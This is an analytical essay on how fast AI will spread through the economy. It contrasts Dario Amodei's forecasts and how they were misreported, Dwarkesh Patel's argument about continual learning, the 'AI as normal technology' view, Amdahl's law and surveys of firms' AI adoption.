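On 17 March 2026, a month after the Patel interview, gentic.news attributed a shorter timeline to Amodei. According to its article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Predicts 50% of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs Could Be* (2026), he had said in a recent interview that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within three years. The site labeled the article as AI-generated. The article's only source for the claim was a post on X, whose author wrote that the jobs would be "eradicated", and the article acknowledged that the post didn't identify the interview.

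The claim therefore can't be traced to its origin. The timing fits the Patel interview, but it also fits the Kamath interview and any others Amodei gave around then. He didn't mention entry-level jobs to Patel.

Established news outlets do not seem to have adopted the three-year version. Instead, they dropped the "one" from "one to five". When the forecast first appeared, Morris (2025) wrote in Fortune that the cuts could come within five years, in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*. On 25 November 2026, Puri (2026) still used that phrase in the International Business Times UK, in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. A reader who counts five years from Puri's article would arrive at late 2031, a year and a half after the original range ends.

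Fortune had given the full range in its January report on the essay. It also reported that Amodei had made the same prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos the week before. In Fortune's February article on the Patel interview, Ma wrote about Amodei's caution in buying compute and his fear of bankruptcy if growth came late.

Other coverage of the two February interviews was also more careful than the report in March. On its company blog, SmarterX gave one to three years as Amodei's timeline for AI that outperforms people at any cognitive task, and stressed that he was less sure how quickly the economy would adopt it. Telecomlive, an Indian trade site, put the order of change in its headline, *‘Coding goes away first, engineering takes longer,’ warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, and gave no date. But the headline kept a phrase that Amodei had immediately corrected. He told Kamath that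 coding was "going away first, or coding is being done by the AI models first". Without the correction, the phrase sounds like the end of a profession rather than a change in who writes the code.

By March, Amodei had made three separate statements that were easy to run together.

| Statement | Where he made it | Period | Odds he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will exist that can do any work done at a computer, including a video editor's job | Patel interview, February 2026 | One to three years | About 50% |
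| After that, trillions in revenue will take time to arrive | Patel interview, February 2026 | One or two years, conceivably five | None |
| AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Axios, May 2025, and the January 2026 essay | One to five years | None |

Someone who combines the three years in the top row with the jobs in the bottom row, and skips the delay in the middle, gets "half of entry-level jobs within three years". In the interview, Patel asked when he would be as happy with an AI as with a human editor, and he summed up Amodei's answer as "So one to three years." A listener could easily take this as a forecast about editors' jobs, but Amodei was predicting what AI would be able to do.

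A second, simpler explanation is that someone may have rounded the old forecast of one to five years to its midpoint, three. Third, someone may have confused Amodei with another guest. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, appeared on Patel's podcast in 2025 and predicted that the number of white-collar workers would fall within two to five years, even without further progress in AI (Fortune, 2025). The first explanation fits the timing best, but nothing in the gentic.news article shows which explanation is right.

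The three-year claim isn't far from what Amodei believes. Three years from March 2026 is March 2029, which falls within his range for jobs, and he would probably accept it as a possible date. But the claim wrongly treats one date in a wide range as a deadline. This cuts at least 14 months from the time he allowed and leaves out the delay that led him to allow so much.

Nothing in the transcript rules out large job losses by 2029 either. Junior office work probably doesn't require the "country of geniuses" Amodei was discussing, so weaker models could disrupt it sooner. But he didn't make that argument to Patel. The closest he came to an employment forecast was the 90% fall in demand for software engineers, and he gave no date for it.

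## Patel's view: the delay is mostly missing ability

Amodei thinks it could take firms a year or more to start using a model for a job it can already do. Patel thinks a truly capable model would need very little of that time, and that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is what the models can't yet do. He called this a "hot take" when he put it to Amodei in February, but he had been arguing it in essays since the previous summer.

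### Why an AI should be easier to hire than a person

Firms hire people all the time, even though a new employee needs weeks or months to learn the job and may turn out to be bad at it. Patel argued that an AI worker would spare the employer most of this trouble. It could read all of a firm's internal messages and shared files in minutes, and copies could share what they learned. An employer who had vetted a model once could run more copies of it. Yet firms pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages and only a tiny fraction of that to AI companies. He reasoned that if firms go to this much trouble to hire people, trouble can't be what keeps them from buying AI labor.

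Patel (2025) makes this argument more fully in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, using an example from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in an economy immediately. An AI that matched people could do whatever those immigrants do.

This is a strong argument about future AI. Much of the fiddly work Amodei described falls to the firm only because the model can't do it alone. A new programmer who lacks a security permission notices, finds out who can grant it and asks. A model that reliably did the same would shorten the delay without any change in the firm.

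The argument is weaker as an explanation of why firms use today's models so little. Firms have had generations to learn how to hire people. They have personnel departments and standard contracts, and everybody knows roughly who is to blame when an accountant makes a mistake. A firm would have to invent all this for an AI accountant, even an excellent one. Immigrants mostly take existing jobs under existing rules, and they face delays too when the rules don't fit them. A surgeon who moves to another country may spend years getting a license despite being as skilled as before.

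Patel also used revenue as evidence. If models had human-level ability, he wrote, people would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, and the AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off". That factor of 10,000 was too high. Amodei put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $9 billion to $10 billion, so even Anthropic alone was only about 5,000 times short of $50 trillion. Patel's comparison also treats revenue as a measure of work done. If a model does a task for a hundredth of what a person would charge, its revenue understates its share of the work a hundredfold. The gap was still enormous, but we can't tell from it how much of the shortfall comes from missing ability.

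### What an employee learns on the job

The main ability Patel finds missing is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from its work over weeks or months, as an employee does. Patel (2025) centered a June essay on this after spending probably more than a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast. He wanted models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write, and he scored them five out of ten. By the February interview, he gave them perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips.

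Patel was bothered less by the low score than by being unable to raise it through coaching. He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker without practice. No notes would be good enough for that. Patel granted that models adapt within a session. When he wrote an essay with one and kept rewriting its bad paragraphs, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, but what it had learned about his taste was lost by the end of the session.

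Patel's podcast is a good test case because its owner is enthusiastic about AI and knows many of the people who build it. It is also a small company, so a slow legal department can't be the reason he employs editors.

But a missing product might explain why models struggled with Patel's podcast tasks. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel's essay that some extra training on examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would probably solve them. Nobody had yet turned that into an easy-to-use feature. Greenblatt also doubted that learning on the job was the main limit for most work. When models of mid-2025 programmed on their own, they couldn't match a person who had three hours, and he blamed this mostly on confusion and poor skills as agents. So Patel could be right that models lack ability but wrong that the main gap is learning on the job.

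His best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and has its own small tasks. It isn't worth building a training program for each task, whereas a person can pick them up from a colleague's remarks.

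Patel supported his view by pointing out that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models could soon learn these skills on the job, he argued, this would be pointless. Amodei told him that the aim is to give models enough variety that they begin to generalize, not to cover every skill. The spending doesn't settle the matter, because a company that expected models to learn on the job by 2027 would still want to sell one that could use Excel in 2026.

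In June 2025 Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even then companies could collect enough data to automate white-collar tasks within five years. Patel put even odds on an AI being able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on one being able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. The four-year gap is a rough measure of how much ability he thought models would still lack once they could use a computer well.

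### Amodei's replies

Amodei first replied that a model can skip the months of settling in by reading a codebase into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time.

Even in programming, the written record is incomplete. A codebase shows what programmers decided, but often not why, or what they tried first and gave up on. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because it had compressed a long session into a summary that left out the reason for the improvement.

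In other jobs, the record is less complete. A video editor leaves a history of cuts, which Amodei wanted the model to study. That history would show that Patel removed a passage, but not whether he found it dull or thought it was wrong. An editor has to ask him, whereas a programmer can test many guesses of this kind by running the code. The biologist's knowledge of her own slides may not be written down anywhere.

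Work like this probably won't follow the same path as coding until someone creates the record. A firm could do that by recording its meetings, asking staff to write down their reasons, and having the model keep notes on every correction. The two explanations partly overlap here, because the model can't learn the job without a record, and the firm needs time and new habits to create one.

Amodei's second reply was that broad training and a long context might be enough without continual learning. He said learning within the context window is like a person's learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He added that a million tokens (words or pieces of words) can hold days of human learning, since a person would need days or weeks to read a million words.

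At 250 words a minute, a million words takes about 67 hours to read, or just over eight working days. Six months of reading at that rate would cover about 15 million words, which is near the low end of the 10 million to 100 million tokens that Patel suggested a model would need to match an editor's first six months. An employee doesn't read all day and forgets most of what she reads, so good notes might need much less space. But they would have to contain the right things, and Claude Code's summary didn't.

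Patel doubted that context windows were growing fast enough. They went from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 in 2020 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, and he said they had stayed in roughly the same range since. Amodei's figure of a million tokens is about eight times the 2023 figure, so growth had slowed sharply but not stopped. Patel also said that people notice models getting worse with very long texts. Amodei replied that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones. Longer contexts are harder to train on, and the chips running the model have to keep intermediate results for the whole text in memory. He called these engineering problems that don't require a scientific discovery. He may be right, but he admitted that he could no longer follow the details.

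In the January essay, Amodei had described a different way for AI to learn from its work. After each release, AI companies measure what a model does badly and hear complaints from customers. They then collect tasks that expose these weaknesses and train the next model on them. Image models, for example, used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought the flaw was inherent. Amodei wrote that companies fix almost every such weakness quickly, often within a few months. This works well for faults that millions of users notice, but it does little for the biologist, because no AI company will build training tasks around one laboratory's slides.

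Both men also appealed to history. Amodei said people had once claimed that language models could handle syntax but not meaning, or that they couldn't reason, and that these barriers had disappeared as models grew. He thought continual learning might turn out not to be a barrier either. Patel expected that solving continual learning would reveal another missing piece of human intelligence, as earlier successes had. In December he had written that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. Both accounts can be true, because Amodei's is about whether models overcome particular obstacles and Patel's is about whether they can then take over a job.

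In his last reply, Amodei said there was "a good chance" of solving continual learning itself within a year or two, or by February 2028. In December, Patel had predicted that an AI company would release something it called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level would take another five to ten years. If Amodei meant human-level learning, he expected it years sooner than Patel did, but he was no more optimistic if he meant an early version.

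Amodei agreed that present models are not a country of geniuses, so he didn't have to win every one of these points. He and Patel disagree about how long firms will take to adopt the models once they reach that level.

### Would geniuses wait for slow customers?

Patel's second argument was that AIs that were real geniuses wouldn't need customers to adopt them, because they could start rival companies. He added that if clinical trials delayed their drugs, they could work on better AI in the meantime.

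Amodei and Patel are closer on start-ups than they sounded. In the January essay, Amodei imagined AI replacing large enterprises with start-ups that need far fewer workers, more than eliminating particular jobs. He wrote that slow diffusion would "merely buy us time". He also told Patel how he expects such firms to appear. Each new model can do things that weren't possible a few months earlier, and perhaps a thousand people experiment with it. A hundred of them launch start-ups, ten of those become big successes, and two or three define how people use that generation of models.

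Yet Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic built Claude Code shows that intelligence isn't enough to enter a new business. Anthropic had hundreds of programmers who could try the tool every day. Amodei is a biologist by training, but he said the company had none of the resources it would need to launch a pharmaceutical business. Geniuses in a data center would have the same problem at first. They could write software for a bank quite soon, but to start a bank they would need a license, capital and depositors who trusted them.

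New technologies don't always need new firms. *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things* (2026), an economics paper, lists polymers, smartphones and cloud computing among those that existing firms adopted successfully. So the threat from start-ups may matter mainly because it makes old firms hurry. Even if few geniuses founded a bank, that would support Patel's belief in a short delay.

### Mowshowitz's verdict

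Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went through the interview point by point and sided with Amodei on diffusion. He had hardly ever disagreed so strongly with something Patel said. He argued that an AI might be cheap to deploy for a firm that knew how, but most firms don't. He said the hard part with Claude Code is getting people to try it, and that even expert users miss much of what the models could do for them.

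Mowshowitz proposed a thought experiment in which all work on new models stops. He predicted that if people had ten years to adapt to the existing ones, they would automate a majority of the tasks in today's white-collar computer work. This is compatible with Patel's 25%, because Patel was counting jobs and agreed that many tasks would be automated. Mowshowitz was also judging models that were more than half a year newer. They disagree over whether a firm can assemble automated tasks into a whole job. Mowshowitz thought that Claude could do most of a video editor's tasks under supervision if someone gave it six months of the attention a new editor gets and kept copious notes, but nobody had tried this on Patel's podcast.

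In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to the June essay, Mowshowitz was already less worried than Patel about continual learning and about many of the particular obstacles. But he also thinks Amodei's position is inconsistent, because the economic effects Amodei predicts are far too small for the capabilities he expects. Mowshowitz said diffusion had never seemed to him a good enough explanation for the difference.

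### Patel changes his mind about the date

In November 2026 Patel shortened his own forecast by years. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

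AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel to revise his forecast. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel accepted that models are much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking deep new questions. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and can find out by running an experiment. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described many other people revising their forecasts that month in response to a report by METR, which had spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research.

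The essay reversed one of Patel's main arguments. In December 2025 he had called it "super implausible" that automated researchers might discover how to make AI learn like a person when they couldn't learn that way themselves. A commenter on his June essay, who had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, had already argued that once AI could do the programming, research would speed up so much that flexible learning would arrive years before Patel's date of 2032. By November 2026 Patel largely agreed with the commenter.

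Patel changed his mind about how soon the missing ability will arrive, but he conceded much less about diffusion and kept his explanation of why firms use so little AI now. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied to a reader who saw nothing like this at work. He repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor", and that models were still worse than people at almost everything.

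If Patel is right on both counts, the economy could change even faster than Amodei expects. AI systems with expert ability in every field would exist by 2030, they would be easier to hire than people, and there would be little reason for trillions in revenue to come a year or two later.

Continual learning at a human level therefore remained unsolved for Patel's purposes in late November 2026, with about 15 months left in Amodei's forecast. But his team was handing parts of the work to AI. In a sponsor's message accompanying *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he described an AI agent that acts as a producer. When his editor posts a rough cut, the agent opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. The message is an advertisement, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent works, but it shows that Patel still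 had a human editor. It is harder to judge how far long context has closed the gap, because the maximum length of a context window is a poor measure of how well a model uses what is in it.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

The timing of growth in AI use can help show whether ability or diffusion is the limit. Low use today and rapid growth later would fit either explanation. If ability is the limit, firms that already pay for a model should give it new kinds of work within weeks of an upgrade, and their use should then level off until the next one. If diffusion is the limit, use should grow for a year or more even without an upgrade, as lawyers finish their reviews and staff change their habits.

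Models rarely stay unchanged for a year. A release also brings publicity, which may prompt a firm to sign a contract it was already considering. Some products would show no jump in either case. Amodei told Patel that making the chatbot smarter no longer helps the average consumer very much, so we could learn little about office work from flat chatbot use after a release.

Comparing firms on the same day avoids some of these problems. A start-up and a food company can buy the same model, so if they do similar work, most of the difference in how they use it comes from diffusion. The work people still do at the firms most eager to use AI is a better guide to what the models can't yet do. Patel's podcast is one such firm, and evidence from a few hundred others would greatly strengthen or weaken his case.

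Programming is a poor test because it has both a good written record and workers who are close to the AI industry. Other jobs have only one of these. A patent office has thorough files but isn't known for adopting new software quickly. A sales team at a young technology company may try every new tool but leave most of what it knows about customers unwritten. If patent offices hand whole jobs to AI first, that would suggest that models mainly lack the context workers haven't written down. If sales teams do so first, familiarity with AI probably matters more.

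The most direct test would be to keep one model in one job for six months and have someone correct it as they would a new employee. If the results improved greatly because the staff had learned to write better notes and instructions, the model had the ability from the first day and the firm needed time to learn to use it. If the model was still making the same mistakes in the sixth month, it lacked the ability, and Patel would be right to keep his editor.

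## The view that adoption will take decades, and what adoption figures show

Amodei thinks trillions in revenue will follow the "country of geniuses" within five years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for exposing inflated claims about AI, expect the economy to take decades to absorb the technology. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to change society in much the same way, at a speed set by people and institutions.

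### Forty years for the electric factory

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into three steps. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, illustrates them with legal research. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. An AI company can speed up invention by buying more compute, but that doesn't make a law firm's partners trust the tool any sooner.

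Their essay gives the example of a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly flagging cases that doctors already suspected. A hospital that has been through this will test the next tool for a long time before relying on it, however capable the model is.

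Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Factory productivity surged only in the 1920s.

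In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners packed the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors. The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but brought few other benefits. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then spread the machines out on a single floor in the order of the work. But that usually required a new building, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money.

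An office that pays for a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is at roughly the same stage as a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old drive shafts.

Reorganizing a firm costs money before it earns any. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes five of them off their usual work for two years to redesign the firm around AI. Output falls by about 5% while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity drops. Their work is valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count a better-organized firm as output. If the redesign works, output later climbs well above the old level, and a graph of productivity over time looks like a J.

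Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, explains the current figures in the same way. In a September 2026 discussion at Harvard, he said that large firms keep their data behind internal barriers, and that models may achieve little until the firms pay to reorganize that data and supply the missing context. He sees the expensive experiments that companies are running now as the bottom of the J-curve, according to 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

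The J-curve is a plausible explanation, but a convenient one for a company that sells AI. At the bottom of the curve, a firm whose reorganization will pay off looks the same as one that is wasting its money. Researchers could tell them apart by checking whether the firms that reorganized first are also the first to outperform their competitors, but nobody has yet shown this outside the technology industry.

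### Are the delays getting shorter?

Steam and computers, like electricity, paid off late. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity only after 1830. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to affect overall productivity much, and using steam properly meant moving workers into factories. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

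| Technology | Starting point | Clear productivity gains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | About 60 years |
| Electricity | Edison's first power stations, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | About 1995 | About 25 years |

Each delay is roughly two-thirds of the one before. If AI continued the pattern, its delay would be about 16 years, and gains would show up around 2038, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and the starting points are debatable. Still, the history suggests that AI will probably produce gains faster than electricity did, and it supports a delay of "more than a decade" much better than one of four decades.

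The analogy is also open to doubt because a capable model can help redesign an office, whereas a dynamo couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. Patel expects future models to need little help fitting into an office. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This objection is fair, because both sides expect a slow start. The objection is weaker for hospitals and courts, where the obstacle is often permission rather than a lack of good ideas for reorganizing.

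Narayanan and Kapoor have since refined their position without shortening the timetable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades." In the same slides he tells policymakers to promote diffusion, so he isn't recommending delay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that disappointment with GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, was a poor reason to agree with them. Their argument doesn't need the models to stop improving, so the mathematical breakthroughs that changed Patel's mind don't refute it.

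This makes the theory hard to test with news about AI models, and its authors seem to recognize that they need other evidence. In November 2026 they announced a nonprofit, STABL, to study the obstacles that stand between AI's capabilities and changes in society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now call advanced AI "transformative" and expect a turbulent period, but they still think human and organizational change will limit the pace more than the models will. They accuse many AI chief executives of believing that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside, and link to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example. That is unfair to Amodei, who spent much of the essay on those obstacles. He disagrees with them about how long the obstacles will last.

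The researcher Ege Erdil is somewhere in between. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Amodei's hunch is that there is about a 50% chance of the country of geniuses by February 2029, so part of their disagreement is about the models themselves rather than adoption. Full automation is also a much higher bar than trillions in revenue, so AI companies could earn trillions in the early 2030s even if Erdil's date is right.

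### The slowest step

Amdahl's law, which Amodei cited to Patel, supports the slow view too. If AI makes a share *p* of a process *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes this many times as fast:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose an insurer takes 100 days to settle a complicated claim, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the claim now takes 28 days and is settled about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the claim would still take 20 days, so the maximum speedup is five times.

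People now account for 20 of the 28 days. If the insurer halved that time, the claim would take 18 days, about 5.6 times as fast as at the start. Under the old procedures, even an infinitely fast AI could only reduce it to 20 days. Past a certain point, then, a firm gains more by changing how it works than by buying a better model, as was also true of the electric factory.

Anthropic ran into this limit itself. In June 2026 Jack Clark, one of its founders, said on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast that its engineers were writing about eight times as much code as they had from 2021 to 2024. The extra code broke the company's continuous integration system, which checks new code and adds it to the rest, and the engineers had to fix it. In *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (The Transcript Desk), Clark describes a cycle he expects across the economy,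 in which work speeds up, a weak link breaks, people repair it, and then the next one breaks.

How long each cycle takes depends on who can make the repair. Anthropic has many employees who can fix software. But if lawyers using AI filed ten times as many lawsuits, a court would need more judges, and it can't appoint them itself.

McCrory divides a job into deciding what to do, doing the work, and evaluating the result. He said on the podcast that AI was advancing fastest at doing the work. By Amdahl's law, an economist who spends half her week on that part can at most double her output until models can also choose good questions or reliably check their own answers.

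For the same reason, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss predictions that AI will bring double-digit growth within the next decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports Moll's list of five things that would all have to go right:

- Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has.
- People would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
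- There would have to be enough demand for all the new output.
- No major AI-related cyber incident could derail trust and investment.
- AI would have to start improving itself through automated research.

If each of the five requirements had a 70% chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of meeting all five would be 17%. They aren't independent, since AI that improved itself would probably also spread faster, so the true figure would be higher. But a long list of requirements is a good reason to doubt any forecast that treats explosive growth as the default, including Amodei's 10% to 20% a year.

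Moll also suspects that AI insiders extrapolate from their own part of the economy, as industry insiders did in Germany's gas crisis of 2022. The German insiders predicted disaster if Russian gas stopped flowing, but the economy coped much better than they expected. The example is a good reason to be wary of trusting insiders, but it fits poorly with the view that adoption will be slow, because the economy coped partly by adapting faster than the insiders thought it could.

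### Faster than the PC and the internet?

Amodei told Patel that AI is spreading "much faster than any previous technology", and his main evidence was Anthropic's revenue growth. One company's revenue isn't enough to establish this. A better test is to compare how many people used AI, the personal computer and the internet the same number of years after each reached the public.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made that comparison in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). In August 2024, nearly 40% of the Americans aged 18 to 64 they surveyed used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) at work or at home. In a follow-up survey a year later, not quite three years after the release of ChatGPT, about 55% did. By comparison, about 20% of people used a PC three years after the first IBM PC came out, and about 30% used the internet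 three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

By that measure, Amodei is right about the two most obvious comparisons. But the economists' first paper also found that, on the job, AI had spread only about as fast as the PC. Amodei's forecast is about the economy, so this result matters more than the headline figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that even the headline comparison overstates AI's lead. The first IBM PC cost at least $1,565 in 1981, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The comparison also ignores how much people use each technology. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month counts the same as someone who uses it all day, and few families bought a PC to use it once a month. The objection about price explains AI's lead but doesn't refute it, because a technology that needs no new equipment does spread faster. The objection about usage is more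 serious, because Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all working hours in 2024, and just under 6% in the 2025 follow-up.

The claim that AI spreads faster than *any* earlier technology is too strong for another reason. In spring 2020, much of the world's office staff moved to video meetings within weeks. Video calling had worked well enough for years, but firms had mostly ignored it until the pandemic closed their offices. Firms can evidently adopt a tool very fast when they have no alternative. Amodei expects competition from start-ups to put similar pressure on them, but the risk that a rival might take their customers in three years is less urgent than the immediate closure of their offices.

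Amodei's claim therefore holds for the number of people who have tried AI, but it is unproven for AI's spread through the economy, which is what he cares about. If AI clearly caused a surge in productivity by the early 2030s, it would have outpaced steam, electricity and computers on that measure too.

### Having AI and working differently

Surveys of firms produce very different figures, mostly because their questions differ. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. At first it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. Late that year it began asking about AI used in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share rose to about 18%, mostly because of the new question.

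Eurostat, the statistics office of the European Union, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of several AI technologies, from text analysis to self-driving robots. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, looks at what its customers buy. Its index counts every customer that pays for AI, but misses firms whose staff only use free chatbots. Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI in their own jobs.

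| Source and date | Who it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, around the start of 2026 | US firms | Any business function in the past two weeks | About 18% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | 20% |
| Ramp, August 2026 | US firms that are Ramp customers | Paying for AI | 56.1% |
| Gallup, late 2025 | US employees | Using AI in their job a few times a week or more | 26% |
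| Gallup, late 2025 | US employees | Using AI in their job every day | 12% |

Ramp's figure is the newest and the least typical, because its customers include many young technology companies. Nolan reports that it rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August. At that pace it would take about seven years to reach 90%. August is a quiet month for business, so the true trend may be faster, but Nolan adds that growth was slowing particularly outside technical industries. This looks more like adoption levelling off after the eager customers have bought than like exponential growth.

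The share of firms that pay for AI does have a ceiling, but their use of it can grow for much longer. Spending is currently a poor measure of that use because prices are falling. Ramp's customers paid about $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 six months later, so an unchanged budget bought about 70% more tokens. Among the 1% of customers that spend most on AI, monthly spending per employee fell by almost 10% to $7,205. Ramp cautioned that this group is small, but firms that pay more than $7,000 a month per employee are clearly doing more than trying AI out.

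None of these surveys measures whether a firm has reorganized its work. Gallup's comes closest, and it found that only one employee in eight used AI every day. Every survey of firms in the table would count a bank as an adopter whether it had rebuilt its lending around AI or only let its staff use a chatbot for emails.

Clark gave an example of the difference in *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), an episode of Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. When his baby bumps its head, he starts dialing the advice nurse and meanwhile asks Claude whether to worry. He can't hand Claude's assessment to his health provider, so he still has to go through a person to get anything done. A survey would record Clark as a frequent user even though his provider does the same work as before.

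Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, explains the slow growth differently. He told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, the AI companies hadn't built a product that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers. If he is right, many firms are slow to adopt AI because they have little worth adopting, which supports Patel's view more than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

### Large and small, rich and poor

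In Amodei's experience, small start-ups adopt AI months before large enterprises. Eurostat found the opposite for firms in general. In 2025, 55% of EU firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 17% of those with 10 to 49.

Part of that gap arises because a firm with more employees is more likely to have at least one who uses AI. If every employee at every firm had a 2% chance of using AI, a firm of ten would have an 18% chance of having at least one user, and a firm of 250 would have a 99% chance. Amodei was also comparing large enterprises with start-ups full of programmers, while most small firms are more like bakeries and builders. Both findings can be true, and neither shows whether large firms get more out of AI. Clark told Cowen that he expected some of the strongest resistance to come from very large, established companies.

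The differences between countries are just as wide. Eurostat found that 42% of Danish firms and about 5% of Romanian firms used AI in 2025. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compares each country's share of use with its share of the world's working-age population. In the September 2025 edition, Israel's share of use was about seven times its share of population, and India's was about a quarter of its share. These figures cover only Claude, which costs money beyond a basic allowance and works best in English, so they may overstate the gap in AI use generally. But they are consistent with Amodei's fear that growth will concentrate in places close to the industry.

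Within the United States, the gap in use between states seemed to be closing. In a January report on conversations from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) estimated that use per person could even out across the states in two to five years, roughly ten times as fast as important technologies spread in the twentieth century. This estimate is the best quantitative support for Amodei's claim about speed, but it is fragile because it extrapolates from about three months of change in one company's data. Use per person could also even out while firms in only a few states changed how they work.

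Public opinion may slow adoption too. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, and 64% said they feared that AI would lead to job losses. This was the most common fear in every state. Clark told Cowen there was a high chance of a political movement to freeze many jobs in "bureaucratic amber". Laws that required a person to sign off on a tax return or a diagnosis would create the kind of step that, under Amdahl's law, limits how much AI can speed up the whole process, and better models would not remove that requirement.

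### The AI expectations gap

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether people who expect rapid change and people who don't disagree about the models or about what happens once the models are good. Five researchers for Anthropic, including the economists Charles Jones and Anton Korinek as well as McCrory, conducted the study by putting mostly the same questions to the public and to the company's staff.

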